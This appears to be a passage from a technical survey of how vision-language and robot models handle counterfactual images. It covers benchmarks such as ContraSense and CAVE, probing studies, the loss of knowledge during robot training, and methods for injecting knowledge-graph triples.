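| Function or state | A burning ice cube | 45.5% |

Each picture comes with six questions, each with five options. They cover an object's type, its colour, how many there are, whether an object is counter-intuitive, how two objects relate, and which description matches the strangest thing in the picture.

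The dataset has 783 pictures with six questions each, which makes 4,698 questions. Lin and colleagues sometimes give 4,698 as the number of pictures too, but the dataset's Hugging Face page, *ContraSense*, lists its size as under 1,000, which is consistent with 783 pictures.

The main score, Contra-Acc, counts only the worst of the six answers about each picture. If *p*ᵢⱼ is how correct the model's answer to question *j* about picture *i* is, from 0 to 1, the score over *N* pictures is

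$$\text{Contra-Acc}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{1\le j\le 6}p_{ij}$$

When answers are marked right or wrong, one mistake reduces the picture's score to zero, so a model that recognises the banana and counts it correctly but wrongly calls it yellow gets no credit. An average over the six questions would partly hide that mistake.

GPT-4.1 passed 470 of the 783 pictures (60.03%), and people passed 752 (96.04%). A picture passes only if every question about it is answered correctly, so the model's score is lower than it would be on single questions. If the model got each question right 92% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would still pass only about 61% of the pictures. But Lin and colleagues also selected questions that go directly against the usual patterns, and GPT-4.1 answered only 45% of those correctly.

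The other seven models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, LLaVA-NeXT-8B, DeepSeek-VL-7B and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision) scored from 36% to 54%. All eight models were old by the time the paper came out, and nobody seems to have published results for newer ones. The 36-point gap between people and the best model therefore applies to models up to early 2025.

Lin and colleagues made a comparison set of ordinary pictures, on which GPT-4.1 scored 86%. This comparison is looser than the one in CDH-Bench, because the ordinary set and ContraSense contain different scenes and partly different questions. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the pictures with noise. On one type of question from the ordinary set, the models still got more than 95% right on average, so these questions hardly required a picture and again allowed shortcuts. On the corresponding ContraSense questions,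 the models did far worse with noise, as intended.

Some errors on ContraSense have causes other than a prior about the world. Most of the models avoided the fifth answer option regardless of its content, and the scoring program counted any answer in which it found no letter as option A. Contra-Acc also doesn't distinguish between calling the black banana yellow and calling it purple. The collapse rate in CDH-Bench is better evidence that models fall back on the ordinary answer.

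### When common sense is needed to see the problem

A person can report that a banana is black without knowing anything about bananas, but has to know what is normal to notice that something is wrong with a scene. *CAVE* (Bhagwatkar, Montariol and colleagues, 2025) tests this ability with real photographs and screenshots from Reddit forums about annoying, confusing or unsafe situations. Of the 361 images, 309 contain at least one anomaly and 52 contain none.

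The model has three main tasks: describing what is wrong, explaining why it is abnormal, and justifying the anomaly by suggesting how it could have come about. For the second task, the researchers tell it what the anomaly is, and for the third they also give it the explanation. If someone had left a tea towel on a lit stove, good answers would be that the towel is touching the flame, that cloth burns, and that the cook probably put it down in a hurry.

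In the first task, a model can overlook an anomaly or report one that isn't there. The F1 score penalises both:

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

*TP* is the number of anomalies the model found, *FP* the number of false alarms and *FN* the number of anomalies it missed. GPT-4o had the highest F1, 51.2% with a simple prompt and 56.6% when told to work through the image in steps. When told what the anomaly was, however, all eight models explained it correctly more than 80% of the time. GPT-4o also judged the answers for both tasks, and its judgements agreed with human ones in about nine out of ten checked cases.

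Bhagwatkar and colleagues conclude that the models often have the relevant common sense but don't use it when interpreting visual input. This seems right, although a written description of the anomaly already contains part of the explanation, as it did in the comparison with videos.

Some errors do come from missing knowledge. One model flagged the star beside button "1" in a lift as an anomaly, apparently without knowing that the star marks the ground floor. In a sample of GPT-4o's false alarms with the simple prompt, 49% were errors of reasoning or knowledge, 44% were errors of perception, and 7% were both. In one perception error, GPT-4o reported a missing chair at a table where every place had one.

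The models' suggested explanations for anomalies were mostly no better than people's. When GPT-4o had found the anomaly itself, its explanations often resembled human ones but were less imaginative, and they tended to involve forgetfulness, accidents or broken machines.

The models tested in CAVE are also old, and some of its labels are disputable, since a person from another country might find a scene normal. Even so, CAVE shows why training a model to ignore its expectations would be a mistake. Such a model would report the black banana correctly but fail to detect anything wrong with the towel.

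### Ambiguous pictures and poor perception

A generated picture that is supposed to show six fingers might show five and a smudge, in which case "five" would be a fair answer. Both teams had people check the pictures. Chen and colleagues required the oddity to be unambiguous and central. Lin and colleagues started with 18,000 candidates, and five experts removed those that didn't match their descriptions or in which the relevant object was too small. The human score of 96% is the best evidence that the remaining pictures are clear. The main results for CDH-Bench include no human score, so the evidence that its pictures are clear is weaker.

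*Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a mixture of generated pictures, web images and altered brain scans, which can be unlike real scenes even when they are clear. GPT-5 scored 78.3% on the originals and 46.7% on the counterfactual versions, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 70.7% and 46.6%. The prompts deliberately included reminders of what is normally true, so neutral questions might have produced smaller drops.

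Vankadaru and DuTell also tested three older open models on ordinary photographs. Accuracy was 22 to 37 points lower when the photograph contradicted the answer the model gave without seeing it. But those answers mostly reflected a tendency to say "yes" or "no" and had little to do with knowledge about the objects. The evidence that common sense overrides what is visible is therefore much stronger for made-up pictures than for real ones.

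The other objection is that a model may answer "five fingers" because it fails to detect the sixth. Chen and colleagues argue that their pairs deal with this, since a model that gets the ordinary picture right can evidently handle the scene. This is only partly convincing, because a model that can't count fingers at all would still get the ordinary hand right by defaulting to five. It would then give the same answer for the six-fingered hand, which would also raise its collapse rate.

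For colour, there is stronger evidence that models detect what they fail to report. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, showed ten open models pictures of recoloured objects, including a blue banana that a model may call yellow. They trained simple classifiers to read the colour from the models' internal activity. The classifiers worked almost equally well whether the model then answered correctly or not. The strength of the changed colour's signal in that activity hardly predicted whether the model would answer correctly. They also inserted the internal activity from a run with the normal picture into a run with the recoloured one. This switched 60% to 84% of the answers from the visible colour to the usual one, which shows that those answers depended on the activity they had replaced.

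That result may not extend to fingers and wings. The newer models in the ActiveVision test were bad at counting even where no prior could mislead them. In CDH-Bench, all eight models had a lower collapse rate for numbers than for attributes. GPT-5.4 chose the ordinary answer in 54% of its errors about numbers and 88% of its errors about attributes. Miscounting probably explains a good share of the number errors, while the attribute errors look much more like a prior overriding what the model saw.

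A closer view can help when details are hard to see. When Sun and colleagues added crops or enlarged views of the relevant part, the two commercial models improved, but several open ones gained little or got worse. Vankadaru and DuTell found that restoring just the unexpected object in a heavily blurred picture increased picture-based answers by 10 to 35 points in the nine models they tested. Sharpening the object in an already clear picture didn't help, so the remaining problem there is how the model weighs the visual evidence.

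### Why added knowledge can make it worse

A system that looks up "banana" in a knowledge base will probably find that bananas are yellow. The model's prior already favours yellow, so the retrieved fact adds no information about the banana on the counter, but the model may treat it as new evidence and count the same expectation twice. Suppose the banana is black, and a slightly poor picture favours black by 100 to 1. With a prior of 50 to 1 for yellow, the combined odds are 2 to 1 for black. If the model also counts the retrieved fact as evidence of 10 to 1 for yellow, the odds become 5 to 1 for yellow.

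Experiments suggest that this risk is real. When Vankadaru and DuTell strengthened the prior by adding a few words to the prompt, the three models they tested this way shifted their answers towards it. In Barua and colleagues' tests, the text carried on average about 1.4 to 3.8 times as much evidence as the picture when both were undamaged. Two of the four models gave pictures more weight than text, yet text that states an answer outright can still prevail over a picture that the model has to interpret. The text in these tests was about the scene in question, however, and a model should give less weight to a general statement about bananas.

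Removing the prior isn't a good solution either. Chen, Hu and Luo (2026), in *When Model Priors Conflict with Visual Evidence*, returned to CDH-Bench and had models score the answer options with and without the picture. Wrong answers about counterfactual pictures mostly matched the option the model preferred without seeing anything. This suggests a correction, which is to subtract the score without the picture, *s*P, from the score with it, *s*I:

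$$s_C(y)=s_I(y)-\lambda\,s_P(y)$$

Here *y* is an answer option and λ sets the strength of the correction. When λ was the same for every yes-or-no question, LLaVA-1.6-34B gained 33 points on counterfactual pictures but lost 14 on ordinary ones, where the prior had been right. The researchers therefore trained a small function to choose λ for each case, and kept the original answer unless the support for a change was strong enough. On multiple-choice questions, this raised Qwen3-VL-32B's score on counterfactual pictures from 66.5% to 74.3% and barely changed its score on ordinary ones (96.5% before, 97.0% after).

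The method needs a fixed list of answers and access to the model's probabilities, so it wouldn't work for a robot that describes a kitchen in its own words. It also still gives wrong answers for a quarter of the counterfactual pictures. But the same principle applies to knowledge supplied from outside the model. A stored fact about where mugs are kept should guide the search while the mug is out of sight, but should have almost no influence once the camera shows the mug on the floor. A system that adds such facts without checking them against the image may do better in ordinary kitchens but worse when something unusual has happened.

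## Knowledge a robot model holds but does not act on

The models discussed so far mostly answered in text. A robot model has to produce movements, and these can fail to reflect knowledge the model holds.

A robot model may have knowledge that it cannot state or does not use to choose an action, so each of these abilities needs its own test. Suppose a robot sees two mugs, one with dried coffee in it, and its owner asks it to put the dirty one in the sink. The model's internal activity may distinguish the two mugs even if the model cannot identify the dirty one when asked. The model may also identify the dirty mug correctly in words and then reach for the clean one.

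The usual measure of a robot model is its success rate, the share of tasks it completes. Kachaev and colleagues argue that this rate combines the effects of perception, knowledge, control and the environment. If a robot notices the coffee stain 90% of the time, knows what it means 90% of the time and grips the mug properly 60% of the time, and these steps are independent, it succeeds in about 49% of attempts. A robot with a perfect grip that picks a mug at random would do about as well. If the clean mug is out of reach, the robot needs no knowledge of dirt.

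### Answering with a cube

Kachaev and colleagues designed a test, Act2Answer, in which the movement is easy but the choice is hard. Two pictures are on a table in front of a simulated robot arm, which has to place a cube on the one that matches an instruction such as "Put the cube on dryer grass". The answer counts as correct if the cube ends up within a set distance of the matching picture's centre.

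The 1,720 questions come from five existing tests for VLMs and cover 12 categories, chosen to represent the seven domains of knowledge described earlier. Each question appears twice, with the pictures in swapped positions, so a robot that always chooses the left one gets 50%. That is also the chance level for random choices. To count as better than chance, a score has to exceed 50% by more than

$$\Delta=1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{N}}$$

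where *N* is the number of attempts. This is 5.7 percentage points for most categories, which have 300 attempts, and 8.3 points for celebrities, which have 140. The two arrangements of a question aren't fully independent, so a margin of about 8 points is safer for the larger categories too.

These are the results for six VLAs, in percent. The averages in the last row are calculated from the category scores.

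| Category | OpenVLA | SpatialVLA | π0 | InternVLA-M1 | Xiaomi-Robotics-R0 | Magma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color | 89 | 87 | 86 | 90 | 91 | 89 |
| Shape | 64 | 83 | 49 | 66 | 82 | 81 |
| Symmetry | 45 | 45 | 46 | 43 | 58 | 37 |
| Attribute | 51 | 48 | 50 | 49 | 52 | 63 |
| State | 49 | 50 | 48 | 53 | 50 | 59 |
| Emotion | 48 | 47 | 51 | 53 | 63 | 72 |
| Counting | 48 | 52 | 50 | 48 | 48 | 51 |
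| Time | 49 | 46 | 48 | 49 | 52 | 77 |
| Public information signs | 49 | 51 | 46 | 54 | 64 | 88 |
| Traffic signs | 46 | 57 | 48 | 53 | 57 | 80 |
| Celebrity | 50 | 55 | 38 | 52 | 68 | 94 |
| Living world | 52 | 49 | 45 | 58 | 56 | 77 |
| Average | 53 | 56 | 50 | 56 | 62 | 72 |

All six models handled color, and all but π0 did better than chance on shape. On the richer categories, most scored close to chance. Magma was the main exception, with good scores on everything except symmetry and counting. Xiaomi-Robotics-R0 was a partial exception, scoring clearly better than chance on emotions, public signs and celebrities.

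The good color scores show that these robots could follow a simple instruction and place the cube accurately, so poor control probably doesn't explain most of the failures. It still could, because a cube that misses both pictures also counts as a wrong answer, and a robot that has some of the knowledge but often misses can score near 50%. Appearance also matters, since π0's color score dropped from 86% to 67% when the researchers made the pictures 40% larger.

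Swapping the pictures showed that SpatialVLA was almost always choosing the same side on symmetry, since it scored 90% in one arrangement and 0% in the other. Xiaomi-Robotics-R0 averaged 58% on symmetry, but it scored 46% and 70% in the two arrangements, so the average is weak evidence that the model recognises symmetry.

Success on ordinary robot tasks hardly predicts these results. LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tasks in which a robot moves household objects around. π0 completed 85% to 99% of its attempts in four groups of LIBERO tasks, yet its average on Act2Answer was no better than a coin toss.

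### What the internal activity contains

To find out whether the models held the answers internally, Kachaev and colleagues used probes, simple classifiers like those that read the colour of recoloured objects from a model's internal activity. They trained a separate probe for each layer, or successive processing step, of the network. Each probe had to predict which of the two pictures was correct, regardless of where the robot put the cube. If a probe is right more than 50% of the time, its layer contains some information about the answer.

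In categories such as attribute, state, emotion and counting, the middle layers of the VLM part were often above chance. Accuracy then declined towards the layers that produce the movement. Kachaev and colleagues summarised this decline as "retention", which compares the best probe in the action part with the best probe in the VLM part, after subtracting the chance level *c* from both:

$$\text{Retention}=\frac{\max_n\,(s_n^{\text{action}}-c)}{\max_n\,(s_n^{\text{VLM}}-c)+\varepsilon}$$

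Here *s*ₙ is the accuracy of the probe at layer *n*, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The paper's printed formula has the action term in both the numerator and the denominator, which would give nearly every model a retention of 1. The published values only make sense with the VLM term in the denominator. For π0, the best probes reached 55.40% in the action part and 64.99% in the VLM part, so its retention is (55.40 − 50) / (64.99 − 50) = 0.360. The paper gives 0.362, and the small difference probably comes from averaging over several tasks. Magma had the highest retention, at 0.87.

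OpenVLA's retention was 0.77 and its best action-layer probe reached 64.6%, so a classifier could read something about the answer from the model's activity, even in the late layers. But the robot chose correctly in only 48% to 51% of attempts on attributes, states, emotions and counting, about what guessing would give.

A successful probe doesn't show that the robot had usable knowledge and failed to use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a network's activity can contain information left over from earlier processing that the rest of the network never uses. The probe also has an advantage over the robot, because researchers train it on the correct answers to this task. Choosing the best of many layers also inflates the scores somewhat, so π0's 55.4% may be little more than noise. A failed probe shows even less, because the information may be there in a form that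 the probe can't detect, as *Representation in large language models* (2025) explains.

Researchers can test whether a model uses some information by swapping internal activity between two runs, as in the experiment with recoloured objects. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) did this with two recent VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They altered an instruction, replaced the model's activity at one layer with the activity from the original instruction, and checked whether the predicted movement came closer to the correct one.

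Both models reacted strongly when the instruction was missing or had its directions reversed, such as "left" instead of "right". They reacted much less when it named a more general category ("fruit" for "apple") or an object that wasn't in the scene. Treating "fruit" as "apple" is sensible if there is only one piece of fruit. But an instruction to pick up something absent should change what a robot does, so the weak reaction suggests the models rely heavily on what the scene makes likely. The experiment tests only whether words influence the movement, so it can't establish whether the model interprets them correctly.

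### Does robot training erase knowledge?

Kachaev and colleagues report that the original VLMs scored about 20 to 40 points higher in most categories than the VLAs built from them. However, the two groups took different tests. The VLAs had to move a cube, while the VLMs received the first camera image and had to say in text whether they saw a certain picture and where it was. The gap therefore doesn't establish that robot training erased the missing knowledge.

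Rewording the VLMs' prompt to be closer to the robot's instruction lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 86% to 55% on emotions and from 81% to 50% on symmetry, although most VLM scores stayed well above those of the VLAs. Some categories were also hard for the VLMs themselves. All except PaliGemma scored between 52% and 65% on counting, so the VLAs had little counting ability to lose.

PaliGemma, the VLM on which π0 is based, scored between 47% and 53% in every category, including 47% on color, where π0 reached 86%. It is more likely that the text test didn't suit PaliGemma than that robot training taught π0 about colors. π0's poor results in the other categories therefore can't show that it lost any knowledge.

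Giving a model the same test before and after robot training is a fairer comparison. Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues (2026), in *Bring Back Language to Actions*, tested PaliGemma and two VLAs built from it. On VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs, PaliGemma scored 53.8%, π0-FAST 9.9% and π0.5 8.2%. On questions about the state of objects in robot scenes, PaliGemma scored 44.4%, π0-FAST 15.5% and π0.5 8.8%. The VLAs had evidently lost most of PaliGemma's ability to answer visual questions.

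An even larger drop, reported in *TwinBrainVLA* (Yu, Lian and colleagues, 2026), helps to explain what they lost. After Qwen3-VL was trained on robot data, its score on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether a certain object is in a picture, fell from 88.87% to 0.04%. A model that had forgotten what every object looks like could still get about half the answers right by guessing, so a score near zero suggests that the model had stopped producing "yes" and "no" in a usable form.

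There is therefore strong evidence that ordinary robot training damages a model's ability to state what it knows, but much weaker evidence that it removes the knowledge itself. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) also calls the evidence on whether web knowledge survives robot training thin. It reports that the developers of another model, ChatVLA, found a breakdown in the links between pictures and words, which they call "spurious forgetting". A model with this problem can't describe the scene it is working in, though it may still have much of the underlying information.

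### Keeping the knowledge in the weights

The simplest remedy is co-training, which mixes robot data with pictures and text, as Brohan and colleagues did for RT-2. In Act2Answer, the three co-trained models (Magma, Xiaomi-Robotics-R0 and InternVLA-M1) did better on average than those trained almost entirely on robot data. Magma accounts for much of that difference, though, and InternVLA-M1 had the same average as SpatialVLA, which was not co-trained. The models also differ in size, design and data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of co-training.

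Lin, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training*, varied the training data of 89 robot models in a more controlled way. Training on robot data alone made the VLM part of a model do worse on picture-and-text tests, and adding suitable vision-language data restored its abilities. The added data also made the robots better at following instructions and at tasks they hadn't trained on. However, having a model write out its reasoning before it moved did not improve its performance in simulation, so being able to state something useful about a task was apparently not enough to improve the action.

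Co-training can also fail to preserve a VLM's general abilities. When Yu and colleagues trained a model on equal parts robot data and general visual questions, its scores on general visual tests still fell steeply. They instead trained one copy of the VLM and kept a second copy unchanged, giving the trained copy access to the unchanged copy's internal activity. With Qwen2.5-VL-3B, this raised average success on four simulated tasks from 52.5% to 58.4%. The tasks, such as putting a spoon on a towel, require little general knowledge, so the result doesn't show whether the robot used the unchanged copy's knowledge.

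Another approach is to shield the VLM from some of the updates. Many VLAs add an action expert to the VLM, and this expert starts with random weights. During training, its errors normally change the VLM's weights too. In *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) argue that these early, poorly directed changes damage what the VLM has learned. When they told π0 to put a spoon in a bin, it ignored the instruction and grasped a piece of trash.

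Freezing the VLM completely doesn't work, because its original training didn't prepare it to control a robot. In tests by Driess and colleagues, robots with a frozen VLM failed entirely. Their method, knowledge insulation, therefore gives the VLM a different source of information about movement. The VLM learns to predict movements as tokens, much as RT-2 did, while also training on pictures and text. The action expert reads the VLM's activity *h* but can't change the weights that produced it:

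$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{tokens}}(\theta)+\mathcal{L}_{\text{movement}}\bigl(\phi,\ \text{sg}(h_\theta)\bigr)$$

Here θ stands for the VLM's weights and φ for the action expert's. The stop-gradient operator, sg, passes activations forward unchanged but blocks the training signal from flowing backward, so movement errors change only φ.

Insulated models followed instructions better than π0 and learned much faster. In one comparison, π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps to reach a similar level. But models without insulation could also follow instructions well when Driess and colleagues included vision-language data in training. This data was particularly important for moving unfamiliar objects into a drawer. Part of the benefit therefore comes from co-training on vision-language data rather than from insulation.

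Several later models insulate the VLM from the action expert's updates. *LabVLA* (2026), a model for laboratory robots, does so because those updates had made the VLM's internal activity less reliable. But Hancock, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?*, found that insulation often makes a robot worse at its tasks. They trained two types of VLA with and without insulation, and with and without movement tokens, and measured how much of three simulated kitchen tasks each one completed.

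| Training | π0.5 design | MolmoAct2 design |
|---|---|---|
| Insulated, with movement tokens | 19.5% | 22.0% |
| Not insulated, with movement tokens | 30.7% | 24.3% |
| Insulated, without movement tokens | 10.3% | 14.5% |
| Not insulated, without movement tokens | 32.9% | 36.5% |

Without movement tokens, an insulated VLM gets no direct information about which movements to make, which explains its low scores. But even with the tokens, both designs did better when the action expert could change the VLM. In a related driving experiment with movement tokens, about 65% of the models' explanations for their driving were acceptable, both with and without insulation. Hancock and colleagues trained each version only once and did not test general knowledge, so insulation could still protect knowledge that these tasks don't require.

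Developers can also try to repair a model after robot training. Aissi and colleagues subtracted the VLM's weights from the VLA's and split the difference into many components, Δ₁, Δ₂ and so on. They then learned how much of each component to add back to the original VLM:

$$W_{\text{merged}}=W_{\text{VLM}}+\sum_k \alpha_k\,\Delta_k,\qquad 0\le\alpha_k\le 1$$

Setting every α to 0 gives the original VLM, and setting every α to 1 gives the VLA. The best mixture raised π0.5's score on VQAv2 from 8.2% to 48.7%, close to PaliGemma's 53.8%, while its success rate on three groups of LIBERO tasks stayed at about 90%. Learning to control a robot therefore doesn't have to destroy the ability to answer questions. But the robot did equally well with and without the restored abilities, so these tasks evidently don't require them. Nobody has yet shown that the merged model would choose the dirty mug more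 often.

### Seeing the evidence and answering anyway

Even if robot training left a VLM's abilities intact, the model could still make bad decisions, because VLMs with no robot training also fail to use what they see. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this "process failure" in *Seeing Is Not Enough*. In one of their examples, a model is shown a picture of several cars and asked "What color is the car?" It can list the cars and their colors correctly and still answer with a single color, when it should mention them all or ask which car is meant.

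Dai and colleagues tested five VLMs on such pictures in four ways. The table shows the range across models in how often they committed to a single answer.

| Condition | Single answer |
|---|---|
| Question only | 96–100% |
| Model first lists the candidates | 10–85% |
| Candidates marked in the picture | 24–100% |
| Marked picture, plus steps to inspect, judge and decide | 9–12% |

The paper's summary gives a rate above 95% for models that had correctly listed the candidates, but that figure comes from the condition in which the models were not asked for a list. The second row better measures process failure, and it varies widely between models. After listing the candidates, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a single answer in only 10% of cases, while Mistral Small 3.2 did so in 85%. Some of these answers may be reasonable, since a person who hears "the car" might assume that it means the nearest or largest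 one, but the experiment has no human baseline.

The part more relevant to a household robot concerns the stage of an activity, such as whether somebody is about to start, is partway through or has finished. A robot needs to judge this before it clears away a pan. On pictures of physical changes, the five VLMs identified the stage correctly 26.7% of the time. General instructions to find the relevant evidence, check it and then decide raised this to 38.3%. Accuracy rose to 80.0% when the instructions also specified which two stages to distinguish and what evidence separates them.

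The extra help made the task easier by reducing the question to two options. In a stricter analysis of the same pictures, naming the two options raised accuracy from 26.3% to 55.7%, and adding the description of what to check raised it to 76.7%. For pictures of drawing and crafts, however, adding the description lowered accuracy from 79.2% to 42.9%.

These results show that a model can see the relevant evidence but still need help applying it, and that the help has to fit the situation. When three of the models had to decide for themselves which stages to distinguish, they chose correctly in only 35% to 62% of the pictures of physical changes, and their final answers were hardly better than with the general instructions. The models answered in text, so these results don't show how a robot would move.

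## Connecting an image or question to a knowledge base

Dai and colleagues had to write the helpful instructions themselves for each kind of picture. A knowledge base could supply such help automatically, provided that a program finds the right entries for a scene and passes them to the model in a usable form. Researchers developed most methods for doing this, called knowledge injection, between 2019 and 2023 on models far smaller than today's, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. But any system that relies on a knowledge base still needs the same steps, and it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the stored knowledge.

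### From a picture to a list of triples

Suppose someone shows a system a picture of the kitchen and asks, "Where does the milk on the counter belong?" The system first needs names for the things in the picture. *KRISP* (Marino, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a question-answering system that runs four recognition programs on each picture. Together they can name about 4,000 places, objects, parts and attributes, and they assign a probability to each name they return. For the kitchen, they might return "carton", "pan", "stove" and "counter". The system can look up anything outside the 4,000 in the knowledge base only if the question mentions it.

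The system then links each name to an entry in the store. Ma and colleagues, who worked with text alone, linked an entry *C* to a sentence *S* if more than half of the entry's words occurred in the sentence:

$$\frac{|C\cap S|}{|C|}>0.5$$

This rule finds the entry "carton of milk" in a sentence about "a milk carton" because two of the entry's three words match. As written, it would also find "glass of milk" in a sentence about "a carton of milk".

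*Improving Commonsense in Vision-Language Models via Knowledge Graph Riddles* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2022) linked pictures to ConceptNet by using software to extract the nouns from their captions and look them up. Its supplementary material (2023) reports a manual check of 50 captions, in which the software had extracted 126 of 143 phrases correctly (88%). Only 68% of the extracted objects had a matching entry in ConceptNet.

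Because most entries are ambiguous words, a match can also have the wrong meaning. A system that mistakes a kitchen counter for a shop counter might retrieve (counter, AtLocation, shop) and treat it as relevant. KRISP seems to have made this kind of mistake when it described a woman in the navy as a marine. Marino and colleagues suspect that stored facts about the colour navy caused the error. Other objects in the scene could help, since a stove and a pan make a shop unlikely, but a program that links each name separately doesn't use them.

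Next, the system retrieves triples that contain the linked entries. Ma and colleagues took only triples that connect a concept in the question with one in a possible answer. Ye and colleagues took every triple with the object at either end and a ConceptNet weight above 0.5. For the milk question, the list might contain (milk, AtLocation, refrigerator), (milk, HasProperty, white) and the unwanted (counter, AtLocation, shop).

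Large knowledge bases need heavy pruning. One of KRISP's four sources, DBpedia, consists of millions of triples that a program extracted from Wikipedia, many of them about films, songs and famous people. Marino and colleagues kept a triple only if both of its ends appeared in the training questions or answers, or among the things their programs could recognise. That left about 36,000 triples from all four sources. Extra triples can also do harm. In *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that the advantage of relevant triples over random ones tended to shrink as they added more triples for each name in a text.

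### Mixing the triples into the model

Ma and colleagues turned each remaining triple into a rough sentence, such as "milk at location refrigerator", and used a small network to turn that sentence into a vector *h*ⱼ. The language model BERT supplied a vector *t*ᵢ for each word of the question and the answer option. A mechanism called attention then computed how relevant each of the *m* triples was to each word:

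$$s_{ij}=w_1\cdot t_i+w_2\cdot h_j+w_3\cdot(t_i\circ h_j),\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k=1}^{m}e^{s_{ik}}},\qquad a_i=\sum_{j=1}^{m}\alpha_{ij}h_j$$

The symbol ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and training sets the vectors *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃. The score *s*ᵢⱼ measures how well triple *j* fits word *i*. The exponentials turn the scores into positive weights α that add up to 1, and *a*ᵢ is the weighted average of the triples. (The full version also converts the triple vectors to the same length as the word vectors.) The last step combines this average with the word's original vector:

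$$t_i'=\text{ReLU}\bigl(W[\,t_i;\;a_i;\;t_i\circ a_i;\;t_i\circ b_i\,]\bigr)$$

The semicolons join vectors end to end, and *b*ᵢ is a similar average that relates the triples back to the text. *W* is another set of trained weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The rest of the model uses *t*ᵢ′ instead of *t*ᵢ.

For the word "belong" in the milk question, suppose the fridge triple scores 2, the shop triple 1 and the whiteness triple 0 (invented numbers). The exponentials are about 7.4, 2.7 and 1, so the weights are 67%, 24% and 9%. The wrongly linked counter has some influence, but the fridge triple has the most. If the shop triple scored 3 instead, it would get 71% of the weight and the fridge triple only 26%. The formula doesn't check whether the linking step chose the right kind of counter. Because the weights must add up to 1, a list of useless triples still gets the full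 weight. The model can limit the damage only through *W*, if it has learned to.

An attention module inside the model is one of several ways to add knowledge. *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (2023) distinguishes fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights through further training, from retrieval, which gives the model extra text when it is used. An attention module has features of both, because developers have to train it and it still needs the knowledge base for every question.

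| Where the knowledge enters | What becomes of (milk, AtLocation, refrigerator) | If someone later corrects the triple |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | A sentence or question for the model to learn from | Developers have to train the model again |
| A module inside the model | A vector, or a connection in a graph | The next question uses the new triple, but the module's training reflects the old ones |
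| The prompt | A line of text such as "Milk is usually kept in the refrigerator" | The next question uses the new triple |

### Does the type of knowledge have to match?

Ma and colleagues used two tests, CommonsenseQA and DREAM. The questions in DREAM are about dialogues from English exams. The results are percentages averaged over three runs.

| Added knowledge | CommonsenseQA | DREAM |
|---|---|---|
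| None | 64.1 | 69.8 |
| ConceptNet triples, through attention | 67.3 | 69.6 |
| ATOMIC triples, through attention | – | 70.1 |
| Further training on the sentences behind ConceptNet | 65.2 | 62.6 |
| Further training on ATOMIC | 61.2 | 58.8 |
| Both ConceptNet methods | 69.0 | – |

ConceptNet helped on the test that crowd workers had written from it, but adding knowledge through attention made almost no difference on DREAM. Further training on a knowledge base that didn't suit the test lowered performance considerably. Ma and colleagues concluded that attention is the safer way to add knowledge and that the type of knowledge has to match the questions.

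A matching triple may contribute little, as one of their examples shows. A CommonsenseQA question asks where a revolving door also serves as a security measure, and the options are a bank, a library, a department store, a mall and New York. The program retrieved a triple placing revolving doors at or in each of the five (for the department store, just a "store"). Only the vague triple (bank, RelatedTo, security) supported the right answer, the bank.

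The breakdown by question type is also weaker evidence than it looks. Further training on ATOMIC lowered the overall score but raised accuracy on questions about desires by 7.4 points, which Ma and colleagues take as support for their thesis. There were only 27 such questions, so the model answered just two more correctly. On questions about prerequisites and sub-events, which come closest to procedural knowledge, accuracy fell by about seven points, or three fewer correct answers in each group. If ATOMIC were mainly a store of procedural knowledge, as Ma and colleagues describe it, accuracy on these questions should have risen under their thesis.

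Oltramari and colleagues report a broader experiment in which researchers turned triples into multiple-choice questions and trained the language model RoBERTa on them. The researchers then gave RoBERTa five commonsense tests without training it on any of those tests' questions.

| Source of the triples | CommonsenseQA | SocialIQA | PhysicalIQA | aNLI | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 47.3 | 67.6 | 65.5 | 57.5 |
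| ATOMIC | 64.2 | 63.1 | 72.1 | 70.8 | 59.6 |
| ConceptNet and three other stores | 67.9 | 54.8 | 72.0 | 70.0 | 59.4 |

SocialIQA is based on ATOMIC and CommonsenseQA on ConceptNet, and each knowledge base gave better results than the other on the test derived from it. On the other three tests, their results differed by less than a point. Matching the knowledge base to the test therefore made a clear difference only when the test was derived from that knowledge base.

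ATOMIC also raised the CommonsenseQA score by 19 points, although nearly half of that test's questions are about locations, which ATOMIC doesn't record. Much of the gain probably came from training in choosing between answers rather than from the facts in the triples.

ConceptNet lacks finer spatial relations such as "on" and "under", so Oltramari and colleagues also built training questions from the spatial triples in Visual Genome. In early results, this helped only on SocialIQA, by about two points.

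### Riddles for pictures

Ye and colleagues wanted to add ConceptNet's knowledge to models that match pictures with text. Such models did badly when the text required common sense. For example, several failed to choose a picture of a lemon when given the text "It tastes sour".

Their method turns triples into riddles. For a picture with the caption "A cat with a box in an office", the software retrieves the triple for "a cat is a kind of animal" and replaces the cat with "this item", giving "this item is a type of animal". The model then learns to match this sentence to the picture. A photograph of the milk on the counter might get the riddle "You are likely to find this item in a refrigerator". After training, the model no longer needs the knowledge base.

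The software produced about 400 million pairs of pictures and texts from 14 million pictures. Riddles made up half of the training material at first and a tenth by the end. Ye and colleagues gave every model the same number of training steps, so the models trained on riddles didn't get more training than the others.

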